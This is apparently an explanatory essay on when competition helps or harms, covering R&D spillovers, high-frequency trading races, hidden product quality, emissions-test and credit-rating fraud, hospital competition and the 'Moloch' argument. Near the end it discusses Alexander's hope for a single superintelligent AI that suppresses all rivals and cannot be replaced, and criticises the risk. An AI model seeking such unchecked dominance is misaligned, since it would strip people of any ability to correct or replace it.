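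Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 American firms instead of 705 and data up to 2015. They estimated that an extra dollar of accumulated research raises the firm's own output by 13.6 cents a year and the whole economy's output by 57.7 cents. The original estimates were 20.7 and 55.0 cents.

Of the estimated 13.6 cents that a company gains from its marginal dollar of research, about 10 come from business stealing, meaning sales taken from rivals, and only about 3.5 from its own higher productivity. Research is still a good investment for society, because the company's ideas add about 54 cents to the output of other firms.

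These numbers depend on strong assumptions, including that all firms are the same size and equally linked to one another. When Lucking and colleagues relied on the tax changes alone, the estimated effect of spillovers on firms' stock-market value fell by two-thirds, but the estimated effect on productivity, which is used to calculate the social return, did not fall. The sample includes only publicly listed companies. The result is also an average over thousands of projects, so a particular race could still be wasteful.

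Even if companies do too little research overall, they may do too much of certain kinds. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, argue that competition draws too many researchers into the most promising problems too soon. Each newcomer to a popular problem reduces the chances of those already working on it. Researchers keep joining until a good problem is no more attractive than the least valuable one anybody works on. A subsidy for all research would increase the total without reducing this crowding.

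### Racing for a few microseconds

High-frequency trading is a contest that benefits outsiders much less. When the price of a stock-index future moves in Chicago, offers to buy or sell related shares elsewhere are out of date for a moment. A trader who reaches one of these offers before its owner cancels it can trade at the old price and make a nearly certain profit. Everyone can see the price move at about the same time, so the profit goes to whoever is fastest. To gain speed, trading firms pay for microwave links, specialized chips and computer space next to the exchange.

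Ordinary market data include only successful orders, so researchers could not see who had lost a race or even that one had taken place. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses London Stock Exchange data that also include failed attempts. The data contain 2.2 billion messages about the shares of Britain's 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

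Races occurred about once a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most often by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because the exchange's computers took slightly longer to process it. Races took up about 0.0001% of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the trading in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races.

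The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated to other stock markets and estimated a total of around $5 billion a year, with results from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. This total is the size of the prize, V. The study did not measure how much traders spend on speed. The global estimate is also based on only nine weeks of data from one exchange.

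Adjusting a price a few microseconds sooner has no obvious benefit for anyone. Society's gain, s, may well be negative, because the people who post offers expect to lose money to faster traders and make up for it by setting worse prices for everyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that investors' trading costs would be 17% lower without the races. They don't object to electronic trading in general, which has made trading much cheaper since the 1990s.

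The races exist because exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. An exchange could instead collect orders for a fraction of a second and then match them all at a single price. This reform, known as frequent batch auctions, reduces contest sensitivity. Arriving five microseconds early would no longer improve a firm's odds, so firms would have little reason to pay for a little extra speed.

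### Goods that people value for their rank

Some prizes are scarce by definition. However rich a country becomes, only a tenth of its people can be in the top tenth of earners, and only a few families can have the best view of the bay. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods and compared competing for them to standing on tiptoe at a parade, where nobody sees any better if everyone does it.

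Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, has argued for decades that rivalry makes much ordinary spending wasteful. Job applicants want to look better dressed than one another, but if they all buy more expensive suits, none of them is more likely to get the job. Frank thinks people therefore spend too much on things others can see, such as houses and cars, and devote too little to savings and free time. He recommends a tax on consumption, with a rate that rises steeply as a person spends more. If everyone in a neighborhood responded by building a somewhat smaller house, the houses would still rank in the same order by size.

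One reply is that the pursuit of rank makes people do useful work. Adam Smith made a version of this argument in 1759. He described a poor man's son who envies the rich and toils all his life for a happiness that wealth will not bring him. But Smith thought the mistaken belief that wealth brings happiness kept people industrious and had led them to farm the land and build cities.

This reply has a weakness when people buy their rank with wages. Someone who works an extra hour for $30 typically produces something worth about $30, and the employer has paid for it. The rest of society gains little except the tax on those wages. If the tax is 30% and the worker values the lost hour at $30, s is about 0.3, so the hour is mostly wasted if the worker spends the money on something valuable only for its rank. Few goods are purely positional, though, since even a larger house also has more room.

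The reply is much stronger when people gain rank by giving something away. Scientists who want to be first with a discovery have to publish it, which lets anyone use it. Donors who compete to have their names on a hospital wing pay for other people's treatment. In such cases s can be far above 1.

### Does escalation mean that rivals are doing too much?

People often recognize a harmful race by its escalation, with each side doing more because the other did. Economists call two parties' efforts strategic complements if more effort by one raises the other's best level of effort, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that level. Neither property shows whether there is too much effort.

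In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, a paper on unemployment, Cooper and John (1988) prove that parties in a Nash equilibrium would all gain by doing slightly less if each one's effort hurts the others, and by doing slightly more if it helps them. Suppose each party's payoff depends on its own effort, a, and on the effort of each of the others, b. In equilibrium, a is already at its best level, so a small change in a makes no difference to the party's payoff. If everyone changes their effort slightly, each party's payoff therefore changes only through b. The proof doesn't depend on how a party's best a changes with b.

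Tullock's raffle shows that escalation can be a misleading sign of how much rivals spend. With a prize of 100, a player's best amount to spend is 10√S − S when the others together spend S. This amount is 16 when S is 4, 25 when S is 25, and 16 again when S is 64, so efforts are complements until S reaches 25 and substitutes after that. In the raffle with ten players, the others together spend 81, so a player who saw them spend more would spend less. The ten players together spend 90% of the prize's value even though none of them is escalating.

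Lucking and colleagues estimate that society would gain if the firms they studied all spent more on research, even though competition between these firms resembles an arms race. They found that when a firm's market rivals have 10% more accumulated research, the firm spends about 5% more on research relative to its sales.

The four possible combinations look like this:

| | Others' effort raises one's own best effort | Others' effort lowers it |
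|---|---|---|
| **Others' effort helps** | Too little: a team whose members each work better when the others work hard | Too little: neighbors who each hope that someone else will repair the shared road |
| **Others' effort hurts** | Too much: two countries that arm in response to each other | Too much: a raffle with ten players |

Cooper and John count only the players' payoffs, so "too much" and "too little" in the table are relative to what is best for the players jointly, not for society as a whole. In the raffle's equilibrium, a player's expected winnings fall by one dollar if every other player spends one dollar more. If each dollar of effort is also worth s to outsiders, the net effect per player is s − 1, as in the earlier test.

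Escalation does affect how far a change spreads. When efforts are complements, a change by one party leads the others to change in the same direction, so a minor scare can lead two countries into a large arms buildup. Cooper and John also show that a game like this can have several equilibria, some with much more effort than others, only if efforts are complements over some range. The same response can help countries disarm, since a country whose neighbor disarms has less reason to keep its own weapons. In the ten-player raffle, by contrast, if one player cut back, the others would spend a little more.

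## When does competition lower quality or safety?

Whether competition makes products better or worse depends largely on what buyers notice. Shoppers can compare the screens of two phones but cannot tell which battery is more likely to catch fire. Battery safety is a hidden quality, meaning a feature that matters to buyers or the public but that buyers cannot see or do not reward.

### The market for lemons

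The economist George Akerlof gave the classic account of hidden quality in his 1970 paper, *The Market for "Lemons"*. A lemon is a bad used car. Owners know from experience whether their car is a lemon, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars of the same model sell at the same price.

Suppose the cars in a town are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each would be worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could see quality, every car would be sold. Because they can't, they will pay only what the average car on sale is worth to them. At a price of $10,000, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody would buy. At $7,500, the owners of the best quarter would keep their cars, and the average car on sale would be worth $5,625 to a buyer, still less than the price. The same happens at any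 lower price p, because the average car on sale is worth only 3p/4 to a buyer. So no cars are sold, even though every sale could have benefited both sides.

Used-car markets survive because sellers find ways to reassure buyers who can't judge a car's quality. Akerlof mentioned guarantees, brand names and professional licenses. A guarantee costs less to offer on a good car than on a lemon, so offering one is some evidence that the car is good.

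The cars in Akerlof's model already exist, and their owners decide only whether to sell. A manufacturer also decides how good to make its product, and competition can change that decision.

### How a firm divides its effort

Suppose a firm has 10 units of engineering effort to divide between a visible feature, v, and safety, h. The true benefit to buyers is √v + √h. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before, so buyers would do best with 5 units of each. But when they decide what to buy, they respond to

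√v + λ√h

λ is the share of safety's value that affects buyers' choices. It is 1 if they see and reward safety fully, and 0 if they ignore it.

The firm also gives safety some extra weight, m, because its engineers have a conscience or because a court could make it pay for accidents. Let k stand for competitive pressure, meaning how much the firm gains by being more attractive to buyers. The firm then chooses v and h to maximize

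k(√v + λ√h) + m√h

At the best split, moving a little effort from one feature to the other makes no difference to this total, so

k/(2√v) = (kλ + m)/(2√h)

which rearranges to

h/v = (λ + m/k)²

Competitive pressure appears only in the term m/k. As k grows, the firm's own reasons for safety count for less, and the split moves toward what buyers respond to. With m at 0.5, the firm gives safety this many of its 10 units:

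| | k = 1 | k = 5 | k extremely large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers ignore safety (λ = 0) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Buyers respond to half its value (λ = 0.5) | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Buyers respond to its full value (λ = 1) | 6.9 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

When buyers respond to half the value of safety and competition is weak, conscience and liability exactly make up the shortfall, and safety is at the ideal 5 units. Stronger competition pushes safety down toward 2. To keep safety at 5 when the strength of competition (k) rises to 5, the weight of conscience and liability (m) would have to rise fivefold, to 2.5. A fine that kept a firm careful when it faced little competition may therefore be too small once competition is strong.

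When buyers respond to the full value of safety, competition also lowers spending on it, but the cut helps them. The sheltered firm was spending 6.9 units on safety, more than its customers wanted, and competition moves the split closer to the one they prefer. A fall in safety spending therefore doesn't by itself show that competition has done harm.

The example fixes total effort at 10 units, but competition can also make firms work harder. With λ at 0.5 and extreme competition, buyers get a true benefit of 4.24, compared with 4.47 under the ideal split. If the same pressure led the firm to put in a little over 11 units for the same price, buyers would be as well off as with the ideal split of 10. That extra effort may be reassuring for a phone with a slightly weak hinge, but less so for an aircraft, where the loss from too little safety can be much larger than the example's square roots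 imply.

### Is the trouble only harm to outsiders?

Even when buyers are informed, competition can make a product less safe than it should be if its safety also affects other people. A heavy car, for example, may protect its own passengers while endangering people in smaller cars. Now suppose each unit of safety protects outsiders as much as the buyer. The total benefit is then √v + 2√h, and the best split gives safety 8 units. Even when λ is 1, competition lowers safety from 6.9 to 5, which is best for buyers but further from the social optimum.

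Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, has argued that intense competition pushes people to cut corners on safety, and to give up other values that reduce performance. In an online exchange with Dafoe, a reader of one of Dafoe's essays objected that competition often makes products safer. Many people pay extra for safe cars and baby products, and companies advertise safety to win them over. When competition does reduce safety, the reader wrote, it is typically because buyers have decided that a small improvement isn't worth its cost. The reader agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but only because unsafe AI harms third parties. In the reader's view, AI safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers.

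Carmakers took decades to make seat belts standard, perhaps because customers didn't want them. When Ford offered belts as a $27 option, only 2% of its buyers took it, and most Americans did not wear belts until decades after carmakers had to install them.

The 2% figure reflects what buyers responded to, which may differ from what belts were worth to them. Buyers may have judged the risk of a crash correctly and preferred to keep the $27, or they may have underestimated the risk. The second explanation seems better, because belts save many lives, mainly their wearers'. If it is right, λ was low, and competition gave carmakers little reason to protect their own customers, even though few outsiders were at risk.

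Dafoe replied that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, more than that of the customer. Competition rewards safety that helps a firm win, as it does any other part of performance, and erodes safety that does not. This claim is close to true by definition, but it makes the disagreement easier to settle, because one can ask how much of a particular product's safety affects sales. It may be most of it for a baby seat with published crash-test results, and very little for the wiring inside a cheap charger.

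Dafoe also argued that competitors may take too much risk even when they endanger only themselves. Someone in a close race can rationally accept more danger to keep up, especially when contest sensitivity is high. Each competitor's effort hurts the others, as in any contest, so a race can be harmful without endangering third parties. For example, two mountaineers who race each other up a cliff without ropes may both regret the race, even if nobody below is at risk.

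### When the customer wants a false result

New York State requires emissions tests for cars but leaves the testing to private garages. It also fixes the fee, so garages can't compete on price. Most drivers want their car to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a driver can cost the garage much more than the test fee, because drivers also tend to get their repairs done where they passed.

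Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car would pass by just under 0.1 percentage points, after the researchers accounted for its model, age, mileage and neighborhood. About 7% of cars fail, so with each additional competitor, roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passes.

Several comparisons suggest that the higher pass rates came from cheating, not from cars in areas with many garages being cleaner in ways the data don't record. Facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a city police department, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Competition also made little difference for cars built from 2001 on. The effect came from older cars, which are easier to pass by erasing the fault codes from the car's computer because the rules allow more missing data for them. Competition had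 no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which have yet to build up a clientele, responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones.

One more garage nearby has a small effect compared with total fraud. Earlier studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. But a garage with no competitor within two blocks may still have one a mile away, so the results can't show how honest garages would be without any competition.

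These drivers know what they are buying, and the people who breathe the exhaust bear most of the harm. Better information for customers would probably make matters worse. If the state published each garage's pass rate, drivers with dirty cars could find the garages most likely to pass them.

Credit ratings involve a similar conflict. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The company that issues a bond pays for the grade, and investors use it for free. Investors want an accurate grade, while the company wants a high one so it can borrow more cheaply. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

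Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which the rating agency Fitch grew at different rates. As Fitch's market share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became a poorer guide to bond yields and defaults. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies with a "junk" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good rating, compared with 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

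One possible explanation is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an honest agency earns 10 a year and values its future business at ten times that, or 100. Selling flattering grades until investors caught on would gain it only 30, so it does better to stay honest. If a new competitor cuts its annual profit to 2, its future business is worth only 20, and selling flattering grades becomes more profitable. In the earlier example's terms, competition has reduced m as well as raising k. The temptation is greater in the ratings business because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so investors are slow to find out who was honest.

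Fitch did not pick its industries at random, so something else might explain the pattern. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's share was not related to an industry's profits or demand for debt. Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch had a large share, so defaults had not become harder to predict. Unrecorded differences between industries remain a concern, so *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) revisits the question.

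Ratings of government debt show a more mixed pattern. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also found that regulatory pressure reduced the temptation to inflate ratings. A new competitor therefore doesn't always lead to more flattering ratings, even when the borrower pays.

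### English hospitals under two sets of rules

England has tried hospital competition twice, with opposite results for heart-attack patients. In the 1990s, public hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, which could compare prices and waiting times but knew little about the quality of treatment. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that competition shortened waiting times but that more heart-attack patients died where competition was stronger. They concluded that hospitals had cut back on aspects of quality that nobody measured.

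In 2006 the government brought competition back with different rules. It fixed the price of each treatment, so a hospital could no longer win patients by charging less. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, and a booking system showed waiting times. A website later added information such as hospitals' death and infection rates.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011), in *Death by Market Power*, compared hospitals that had many potential rivals with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. They measured market concentration with an index that is high when a few hospitals treat most of an area's patients. After the reform, where concentration was 10% lower, the death rate following a heart attack was about 2.5% lower, or about a third of a percentage point against an average of 13.2%. Deaths from other causes also fell and patients went home sooner,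 without a rise in spending.

A hospital could improve its figures by sending dying patients home, so Gaynor and colleagues also counted deaths outside the hospital within 30 days of a heart attack. The result was similar. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of the version published in 2013, reports a difference of 2.3 percentage points in heart-attack survival between the hospitals facing the most and the least competition. It puts the benefit from fewer deaths at about $479 million a year.

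Competition saved heart-attack patients even though they arrive by ambulance and rarely choose their hospital, most likely because managers who wanted to attract other patients ran the whole hospital better. A 2015 survey of English hospitals, which the association also describes, found better management where there was more competition. The firm in the worked example could improve one feature only by taking effort away from another, but good management can improve visible and hidden quality at the same time.

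The reform did not work for every treatment. *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found that hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements after the reform, and that patients waited longer for them. The researchers think this is because hospitals lost money on these operations at the fixed price. A hospital that receives £5,000 for an operation that costs it £5,500 loses £500 on every patient it wins from a rival, so it has no financial reason to compete on quality unless the price rises above its cost.

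Adding competitors may also do little for quality by itself. *The Impacts of Private Hospital Entry on the Public Market* (2020) reports that a reform bringing private hospitals into publicly funded care increased capacity but barely improved quality at existing public hospitals. *Choice of hospital*, by Gutacker, Siciliani and colleagues, points out that the effects of competition depend on which kind of quality patients respond to. For example, a patient choosing a hospital for a hip replacement might care about how well people walk afterward, which is hard to judge from a hospital's death rate.

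Publishing a measure of quality can also backfire if the measure is easy to manipulate. Schools in England and America compete for pupils partly through test results. Stucke and Ezrachi's *The Race to the Bottom* describes an English head teacher who altered pupils' tests and later explained that the school lost money with every child who left. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating in at least 44 schools and accused nearly 180 employees, including 38 principals. Parents could no longer tell from the scores what their children had learned. Deaths are much harder to falsify, which may be one reason publishing more information about hospitals did not lead to the same kind of fraud.

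### Scientists in a hurry

Even when everyone can see quality, competition can lower it by rewarding something else, such as speed. Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work." Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found a similar problem in modern structural biology. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures such as how fine a detail the data can resolve. But most of the credit goes to the team that publishes first, so a team that takes longer to improve its structure risks losing that credit to a rival.

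Hill and Stein used facts known before a project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to attract competing teams than those at the 10th. Researchers finished the higher-ranked projects more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, which suggests that competition does the most damage to the most important work.

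Important proteins might also be harder to study. Hill and Stein therefore looked at federally funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of structures and who care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The quality of their work suffered less on important proteins than other researchers' work did, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields who thought a project was highly competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

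Later teams eventually make up most of the lost quality, but they usually have to run a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these extra experiments have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Their estimate doesn't subtract what other scientists gained by having a rough structure two months earlier, which could be a lot for a protein that many people need for a new drug.

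### Does competition weaken people's conscience?

In the worked example, competition outweighs a firm's conscience without changing it. But competing may also make people care less about right and wrong. In an experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech found that people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments gave mixed results.

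Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to settle the matter by asking research teams around the world to design their own tests. They ran 45 designs online with 18,123 randomly assigned participants. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and some could win a bonus by reporting more than another participant. In another, participants competed at a tedious slider task and then decided how much money to give to charity.

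On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers usually call an effect of around a fifth small. The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. In one of the two main analyses, eight of the 45 designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, two gave such evidence that it made them behave better, and 35 showed no clear effect. Anyone who had run only one of these experiments could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

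If competition does harm mainly by rewarding bad behavior, the effect should be larger when cheating helps people win. Cheating helped in 26 of the 45 designs, including the one with the puzzles. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these designs and the rest, but they had too few designs to detect a modest difference. The participants were also strangers playing for small sums, so the results are weak evidence about a manager who could lose a business. Still, they aren't strong evidence that competition does most of its damage by corrupting people's values.

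### Products that compete for attention

In the markets above, competition improved quality when customers wanted it, could recognize it and could switch providers. Competition did harm when customers chose on some other basis, or when they wanted a result that hurt other people. Information that is hard to fake can help patients choose a good hospital, but emissions tests need better enforcement, because more information would not change what drivers want.

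How soon customers find out about a defect also matters. Nguyen gives the example of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone, which analysts think the company rushed out to compete with a new iPhone. Its batteries started catching fire soon after it went on sale in 2016, and Samsung had to withdraw it. The problem with the Boeing 737 MAX took longer to come to light. To answer a new Airbus quickly, Boeing put larger engines on an old design and added software to correct for their effect on the plane's handling. Airlines liked that their pilots would need little new training. But Boeing told airlines and pilots too little about the software, and after it malfunctioned, two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The airlines could see the savings on training when they ordered the plane, while their passengers and crews bore most of the risk.

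Apps funded by advertising have several of the features that accompanied bad results in other markets. Users can tell at once whether a short video is entertaining, but they have much more trouble telling how a year of scrolling affects their sleep or concentration. Advertisers pay for the app, as bond issuers pay for ratings, and they want people's time. Some of the harm may fall on people who don't use the app, as Bursztyn and colleagues found for students who felt left out of TikTok and Instagram. These features suggest that rival apps will copy whatever holds attention and neglect their users' long-term interests.

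Nguyen writes that social media platforms have become more alike, and that online businesses use tricks such as countdown timers, which make a product seem scarce, and subscriptions that people can start without thinking. Nguyen also argues that competing for attention favors companies that can spend heavily on advertising over companies with better products.

These examples do not separate the effect of competition from the effect of advertising. A company that owned every social media app would still earn more when people spent more time on them, and it would still compete with sleep for that time. To measure how much competition adds, researchers would need to compare similar apps under more and less competition, as Bennett and colleagues did with garages. A later section describes another way to study the question, through experiments with language models trained to win audiences.

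Competition could help if a company offered a calmer social app and charged its users instead of advertisers. The company would then have a reason to please its users, but they would still have to notice the benefit and pay for it. The company would also have to persuade their friends to switch, since few people want a social app their friends don't use.

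## Does every competition turn destructive once it is intense enough?

English hospitals competed under two sets of rules with opposite results, which suggests that what a competition rewards matters more than how strong it is. Alexander's essay on Moloch is more pessimistic. He argues that if a competition is strong enough and lasts long enough, rivals who give up any value that puts them at a disadvantage will replace those who keep it.

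### The long-run argument

One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats whose population has grown until there is barely enough food. Some of the rats make art. Others give it up and spend the time looking for food, so more of their young survive. After enough generations no rat makes art, though none of them decided to abolish it. He thinks the same happens to garment makers who would like to pay their workers more. Those who do must charge more, so they lose their customers to those who don't.

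Even weak competitive pressure can nearly eliminate a costly value, given enough time. Suppose the firms that keep the value start as half of an industry and shrink by 1% a year relative to the others. They make up 27% of the industry after 100 years and less than 1% after 500. If they shrink by 10% a year, they fall below 1% in 44 years. In this model, more intense competition speeds up the decline but doesn't change the outcome.

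The result depends on firms never changing their minds. Suppose that each year a share μ of the ruthless firms adopts the value, perhaps because a new owner cares about it, while the firms that have it shrink by a share s relative to the rest. If p is the share of firms with the value, p gains about μ(1 − p) a year through conversions and loses about s·p(1 − p) through competition. The two balance when

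p = μ/s

With μ at 0.2% and s at 1%, a fifth of the firms keep the value indefinitely. If s rises to 10%, only one in fifty does. More intense competition now makes the value much rarer but never eliminates it.

Alexander himself gives an example of such leakage. Some Christian groups encourage very large families and calculate that, with eight children per couple, they could grow from 2% of the population to half of it in three generations. But one of the movement's articles says that 80% of children from very religious families leave the faith. At that rate, each generation of believers would be 20% smaller than the last.

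### Four restraints

Alexander knows that the world doesn't look like the rats' island, and names four things that hold the process back. He trusts only the last, coordination, to work for long.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while they hardly need to compete. Alexander thinks people in rich countries live in such a period, because production has grown faster than population. The period would end if workers could multiply as quickly as resources. Minds that ran on computers could make that possible, because they could copy themselves in minutes, while people take decades to raise a child.

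Physical limits are the second restraint. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so even an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to feed them. This protection is weak, since plantations in the American South were both brutal and profitable. Alexander expects technology to weaken it further, with drugs that replace sleep or robots that don't need it.

The third restraint is that competitors often have to please people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let the quality of its coffee fall too far, because Americans would stop buying it, or let wages fall too far, because Ethiopians would stop working there. Alexander calls this restraint fragile. The owner might find a pesticide that raises the yield but makes drinkers ill without their knowing why, which is a case of hidden quality. A baby boom might leave five applicants for every job, so the owner could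 cut wages, or a robot might pick coffee for less than any worker, so the owner would no longer need to please workers at all. The plantation might also destroy the home of a rare bird that neither its workers nor its customers care about. Democracy has the same weakness when a good policy loses votes.

The fourth is coordination, by which Alexander means an agreement and some way to enforce it. Governments, guilds and groups of friends all supply both. Students who shun cheaters, for example, enforce a rule against cheating without the school's help. Technology makes it easier for people to organize, but it can also create markets that no government can trace or stop. An AI more powerful than everyone else combined would not have to accept anyone's rules.

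Alexander therefore hopes for a single superintelligent AI that shares human values and can suppress all rivals. That may be the only lasting escape from destructive competition if the long-run argument is right. But nobody could replace such an AI if its values turned out to be slightly wrong, so his plan takes an enormous risk to avoid a smaller one if the argument is too pessimistic.

### What a thin profit margin rules out

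The argument is easier to judge when applied to an ordinary firm. Suppose a factory has sales of $100 million a year and costs of $90 million, a profit margin of 10%. Its owner wants to spend $4 million a year on filters that keep the air clean for the neighbors. Customers won't pay extra for this, but the firm would still make $6 million a year.

A second factory has the same sales but costs of $99 million, so its margin is 1%. If it buys the filters, it loses $3 million a year. With $12 million in the bank, it can cover that loss for four years.

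If a law makes every factory buy the filters, each factory's costs go up by $4 million. If prices then rise by 4% and buyers keep buying, the second owner's firm again makes $1 million, and the buyers pay for the cleaner air. This works only as long as no factory outside the law's reach can sell them the same goods for less.

With a wide profit margin, the owner of the first factory can afford the filters but may buy a yacht instead. Thin margins also rule out some bad conduct. An employer who refuses to hire women has to pay more for equally good workers, and a firm with a 1% margin can't afford that for long. Intense competition stops firms from spending money on anything that doesn't help them compete, whether it is admirable or not.

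### Real competition is imperfect

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that most have not led to the destructive outcome Alexander describes. Most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on their armies. Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and many families spend sensible amounts on housing. Scientists have cooperated to challenge poor statistical methods, although each of them had a reason to leave the job to others.

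Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that perfect competition, the extreme case, would destroy everything except what it rewards, and that the restraints of ordinary life would not hold against an extremely powerful AI. But perfect competition requires many sellers of an identical product, free entry and exit, and buyers who know everything about the market, and few real markets come close. He thinks people despair because they assume the extreme case describes the present.

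His list is good evidence that such traps close slowly, if at all. It can't show what would happen over thousands of years, the period Alexander worries about most.

Some readers with a background in economics thought Mowshowitz had conceded too much. Perfect competition removes only excess profit, meaning profit above what the owners could earn elsewhere. In the earlier price-war example, if the two sellers had cut their price to their cost of 4, they would have earned no excess profit, but the buyers would have gained at least 700.

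Mowshowitz replied that he meant a world in which every market is perfectly competitive, including the labor market. Buyers are workers too, and if their wages fall to the minimum they need to survive, cheap goods help them little. But wages fall that far only if the number of workers keeps growing whenever pay rises above that minimum. For two centuries, people have instead had fewer children as they became richer. The argument would be much stronger if workers could copy themselves.

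Mowshowitz also describes markets that are worse for sellers than perfect competition, because the sellers can't easily leave. Firms spend heavily to enter a new business, each hoping to dominate it later, and then sell below cost while they wait for the others to give up. His examples are ride-hailing companies and, at times, airlines. Fisher's railroads were in a similar position once they had laid their track.

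### Crises favor firms with something in reserve

Mowshowitz's other main point is that the most ruthlessly efficient competitor is often fragile. Suppose a lean firm grows by 3% in an ordinary year, while a cautious firm grows by 2% because it keeps spare cash and trains more staff than it needs. After 19 ordinary years, the lean firm has grown by 75% and the cautious one by 46%. Then a crisis halves the lean firm, leaving it 12% smaller than when it started, but doesn't harm the cautious one.

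Competition over the whole 20 years therefore favors the firm that seemed to be losing for 19 of them. Similarly, societies where everyone is too busy competing to maintain bridges or raise children may do well only until something goes wrong and other societies replace them.

This restraint protects only what helps a firm in a crisis, such as spare cash and perhaps a loyal workforce. It probably doesn't protect clean air for the neighbors. The restraint also requires crises to happen often enough. If the crisis came once in 80 years, the lean firm would come out ahead despite losing half its size. Governments that rescue failing firms also weaken the restraint, because they help the lean firm survive.

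### Can rivals trade good traits for bad ones?

Alexander's argument assumes that a competitor can always gain by giving up a little more of what people value. Another criticism is that whether this is true depends on how the traits that bring success combine. Political parties, for example, win votes with both appearance and substance. If either is enough to win votes, a party can put all its effort into whichever is easier. But a party that needs some of each can give up only so much substance.

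Suppose a party has 10 units of effort to divide between appearance, a, and substance, b. In the first case, its appeal to voters is

1.2a + b

Each unit of appearance adds more than a unit of substance, so the best choice is 10 units of appearance and none of substance. In the second case, its appeal is

a^0.8 × b^0.2

A party without any substance now has no appeal. A party does best by putting 8 units of effort into appearance and 2 into substance, because shifting a little effort either way would not increase its appeal.

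More intense competition moves parties closer to the winning mix in both cases. A party that could once keep 5 units of substance has to come down to 2. But in the second case it has no reason to go below 2, however intense the competition, because it would then lose.

Whether real competitions resemble the first case or the second is a factual question, and the answer can vary by trait and over time. The 2 units would shrink if parties learned to fake substance convincingly and grow if voters became better informed. Journalists would want to report on poisoned coffee, so Alexander's plantation might not get away with the pesticide for long. Even according to this criticism, an AI might have goals that leave no room for anything people value, but competition does not have to end that way.

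### How much unselfishness would help?

Alexander's examples mostly concern people who think only of themselves. Some critics reply that people are not that selfish, and that even a little concern for others would let them escape most of the traps. His fish farming example can be used to test this claim. A thousand farms on a lake could each earn $1,000 a month, but each farm without a filter costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If no farm uses one, they all earn nothing. If every farm does, each earns $700, but a farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999.

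That farmer gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total. Someone who values a dollar lost by a neighbor at w dollars will keep the filter running if

999w > 299

so w has to be about 0.30. Caring about each of 999 neighbors almost a third as much as about oneself is a lot to ask. If w is 0.05, every farmer switches the filter off.

Concern for others can help more when it leads people to set up rules. The farmers could all sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs and that lets a court fine anyone who switches off a filter. Each farmer would earn $700 with the contract and nothing without it, so even a selfish one has a reason to sign. The contract needs a court to enforce it, and a farmer who holds out for a bribe can still block it. But people do create such arrangements, often without a government telling them to.

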